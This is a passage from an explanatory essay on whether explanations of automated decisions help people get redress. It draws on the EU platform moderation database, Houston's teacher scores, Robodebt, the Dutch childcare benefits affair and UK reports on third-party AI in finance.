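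Much of the standardisation comes from the form, in which platforms choose the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground and the category of content from fixed lists. They then add short passages of text, often reusing the same wording. Nearly all statements cite the platform's own terms, and very few cite a law. Readers can learn almost nothing about what was wrong with a post from one much-used category, "scope of platform service". Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements from November 2023 for *Automated Transparency* (2024), and concluded that the database's design gives platforms a great deal of discretion over how much they disclose.

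Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the statements with the platforms' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. Charis Papaevangelou and Fabio Votta analysed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms in *Trading Nuance for Scale?* (2025). They found that the platforms had made most of the decisions automatically and applied them uniformly across the EU.

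Researchers can use the database to compare platforms, but they can't check whether any given reason is correct, because entries don't include the post. If a platform mislabels a joke as hate speech, the entry looks the same as one for actual hate speech. Only the user and the platform can see both the reason and the post, so appeals are the main way errors are discovered.

Many appeals against platforms' moderation decisions succeed. By the European Commission's count, users had challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30%. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

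Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right. The figures also don't show that the statements of reasons helped. Every user is supposed to get one, so there is no group without statements to compare against, and a user who knows what she posted may recognize a mistake just from learning that the post was removed. Loan applicants have a harder time recognizing mistakes, since they may never have seen the data that counted against them.

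### Houston's teacher scores

From the early 2010s, the Houston Independent School District in Texas rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved on standardised tests compared with pupils across the state. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective. In 2014 several teachers and their union sued.

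The teachers complained that nobody could check their scores, and they did not have to show where the model had gone wrong. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district did not verify the scores it bought. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any individual teacher could have, yet still could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it would not correct a mistake in one person's score once the analysis was complete. A correction would have meant paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

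In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge rejected their separate claim that using the scores was irrational. The district settled in October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify, and paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs.

The outcome depended on a court that could order access and an expert who reported that even this access was not enough. An explanation like those in refusal letters would have helped the teachers little. If SAS had told a teacher that her pupils' mathematics results lowered her score, she still could not have known whether it had matched the right pupils to her class or calculated their progress correctly. However, the case never established how many scores were wrong, and the settlement applied only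 to Houston.

### Robodebt

The Australian welfare-debt scheme mentioned earlier, popularly known as Robodebt, ran at full scale from 2016 to late 2019. The government averaged a person's yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lived on benefits with no earnings would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system would treat their truthful reports of no income as false and bill them for the benefits.

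This model is about as readable as a model can be. Recipients found the fault by comparing the debt notices with their old payslips. By January 2017 campaigners and journalists had explained it publicly, but the government kept using the model for almost three more years.

The bodies that should have stopped the scheme each saw part of the problem. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the letters for not making clear that the scheme would use averaging if people didn't supply their own figures. The Ombudsman asked for clearer information and better support but did not rule on whether averaging was lawful. A month earlier Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government could have appealed to a level that did publish, but it accepted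 the result in that case and kept using the method on everyone else.

Lawyers had to bring a test case to get a public answer. When Victoria Legal Aid took Madeleine Masterton's case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. In November 2019 the government conceded the case of a second client, Deanna Amato, and the court declared her debt invalid. By then the government had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

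In 2021, a judge approved a class-action settlement and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, which could compel officials to testify and hand over documents, reported in 2023. It turned out that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan did not comply with the law.

Robodebt's explanation was true, simple and widely known, but for several years it changed only individual outcomes. Each cancelled debt also removed a case that might have produced a ruling for everyone else. This is a serious problem for the idea that informed individuals will hold an institution to account one appeal at a time. The explanation was still useful, because without it fewer people would have looked for a lawyer.

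### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. Much of the damage came from a harsh reading of the law, under which a parent who had failed to pay a small part of her own contribution could have to repay the whole year's benefit.

From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose whom to investigate. The model learned from past cases, and the applications it scored as riskiest were sent to an employee. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the employee was not told why an application had received a high score, and the parents knew even less. Much of the law relies on the human reviewer, but this reviewer had no model explanation or other way to tell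 a suspicious application from one that the model had flagged because of nationality.

The first people to see the pattern were parents at a childcare agency in Eindhoven, whose benefits the authority had stopped in 2014, and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez. Many of her clients had the same story, so she had evidence of a pattern that no single parent had. The National Ombudsman took up the cases of more than 200 families and reported in 2017 that the authority had treated them unfairly. From 2018 the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published a long series of revelations, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents.

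When parents finally received their files in late 2019, some pages were almost entirely blacked out. In a 2017 internal memo, one of the authority's lawyers had advised that the authority was in the wrong and should compensate parents. Parliament did not receive the memo until 2020.

The courts were also slow to help, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule of full repayment until October 2019. In 2020 the data-protection authority, which could examine the system itself, found that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings that December, and the government resigned the following month. The data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

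A counterfactual explanation could have revealed the nationality problem, but the authority had little reason to volunteer one. An explanation also would not have changed the repayment rule, which was separate from the model and did the most financial harm.

In all three cases, the people affected suspected a fault long before any official body confirmed it, and they made progress when a lawyer or a union combined their individual cases. These examples don't show how faults in automated systems usually come to light, since each is famous because somebody exposed it. A flaw may stay hidden if the people it harms never discuss it with each other. Scandals also exclude the systems that investigators examined and cleared.

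The Apple Card is an example of the latter. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, and that customer service could not say why. The missing explanation helped start an investigation by New York's financial regulator, which settled the matter by analysing data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination by the issuing bank, Goldman Sachs, but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

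### When several companies hold the evidence

In Houston the district made the decisions while SAS held the code. Arrangements like this are now common in finance. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that UK financial firms rated as highly material in the 2026 survey, up from 35% in 2024, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. (Materiality here is mainly a system's importance to the firm, though the 2024 survey let firms take the number of customers into account.)

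Only 24% of responding firms reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI for 34%, and about half found it difficult to oversee systems that outsiders supplied or strongly influenced. The firms were reporting to their regulators and had a reason to sound well informed, so 24% may be too high. The figures cover all kinds of AI, including coding assistants, and don't show how many lenders fail to understand a credit score they have bought.

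A contract can oblige the vendor to answer questions, but the information needed to answer them may no longer exist. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for a privacy professionals' association, identifies companies' incomplete records as the main problem. Companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service but tend to leave out the model version, the prompt, any documents the system retrieved, the thresholds, and the processing that came after. Vendors also update or replace the models they host. This account is based on practitioners' experience, and there are no figures on how often it happens.

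The invented lender could easily get into this position. Suppose it buys its scores from an agency and stores only the applicant's three features, her score of 38 and the refusal. By the time she complains six months later, the agency has dropped the penalty for combining low income with high credit use, and the lender has lowered its cut-off to 45. Her file would now score 46 and be approved. Any explanation the two firms generate from their current systems would describe that approval, so it could not account for the refusal. They would need the agency's old formula and the lender's old cut-off to reconstruct the decision.

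The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year on problems of this kind, taking over 70 written submissions and holding ten hearings. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concluded that AI systems are often opaque and that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. The committee also found that gaps in the law will leave some people without redress, and that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to identify risks.

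According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' summary of its findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), people also lack effective ways to challenge decisions, and having a human in the process does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. The Dutch reviewers, for example, saw a high score but no reason for it.

Evidence from New York supports the point about awareness. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish a bias audit and notify candidates if they use certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because an employer can decide that its software falls outside the legal definition, and outsiders can't tell whether it is right. But applicants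 who don't know that software ranked them won't ask for an explanation, even if they have a right to one.

The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a single oversight body that can impose sanctions. Organisations using AI with significant effects on people would have to declare it and give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for", as quoted in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). This wording covers a system's purpose, so it would tell the loan applicant that her lender uses AI to assess credit risk, but not necessarily why she scored 38. A duty of due diligence on every company in the supply chain, which the committee also proposes, might help her more if it led the agency and the lender to keep the records she needs. The government had two months to respond, but the deadline passed with no commitments, according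 to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

The committee relied on testimony and submissions, many of them from experts and campaigners with a position on the issue. This is a reasonable way to find out what can go wrong, but it can't provide an estimate of how many people have lost a job or a loan through an opaque system, or how many of them tried and failed to get redress.

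### Missing comparisons

The most useful evidence would come from real cases in which some people received an explanation and similar people did not. A few studies come close. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit, where moderators explain only some removals. Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots. However, moderators choose when to explain, and they may do so more often for users who seem willing to learn.

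Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman avoided that problem with a randomised experiment on more than 400,000 customers of the US student lender Sallie Mae. Customers who received messages telling them that they could view their credit score made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose slightly. The customers had not been refused anything, and the messages did not explain a decision.

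Both studies concern recourse and suggest that information can help people meet an institution's standards. Neither measured whether the institution corrected its own mistakes or changed a bad rule. No published field study seems to have tested whether refused applicants get decisions reversed more often when they receive an explanation, or whether lenders that explain more later make fewer errors.

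A randomized trial would not be very hard to run. US lenders can't withhold the principal reasons for a refusal, but they could add more information to a random selection of refusal letters, such as a list of the accounts behind each reason or the changes that would have led to approval. Researchers could then count the disputes, the errors that applicants found and the refusals that lenders reversed. The lender would have to agree to publish the results, including the number of people it had wrongly refused.
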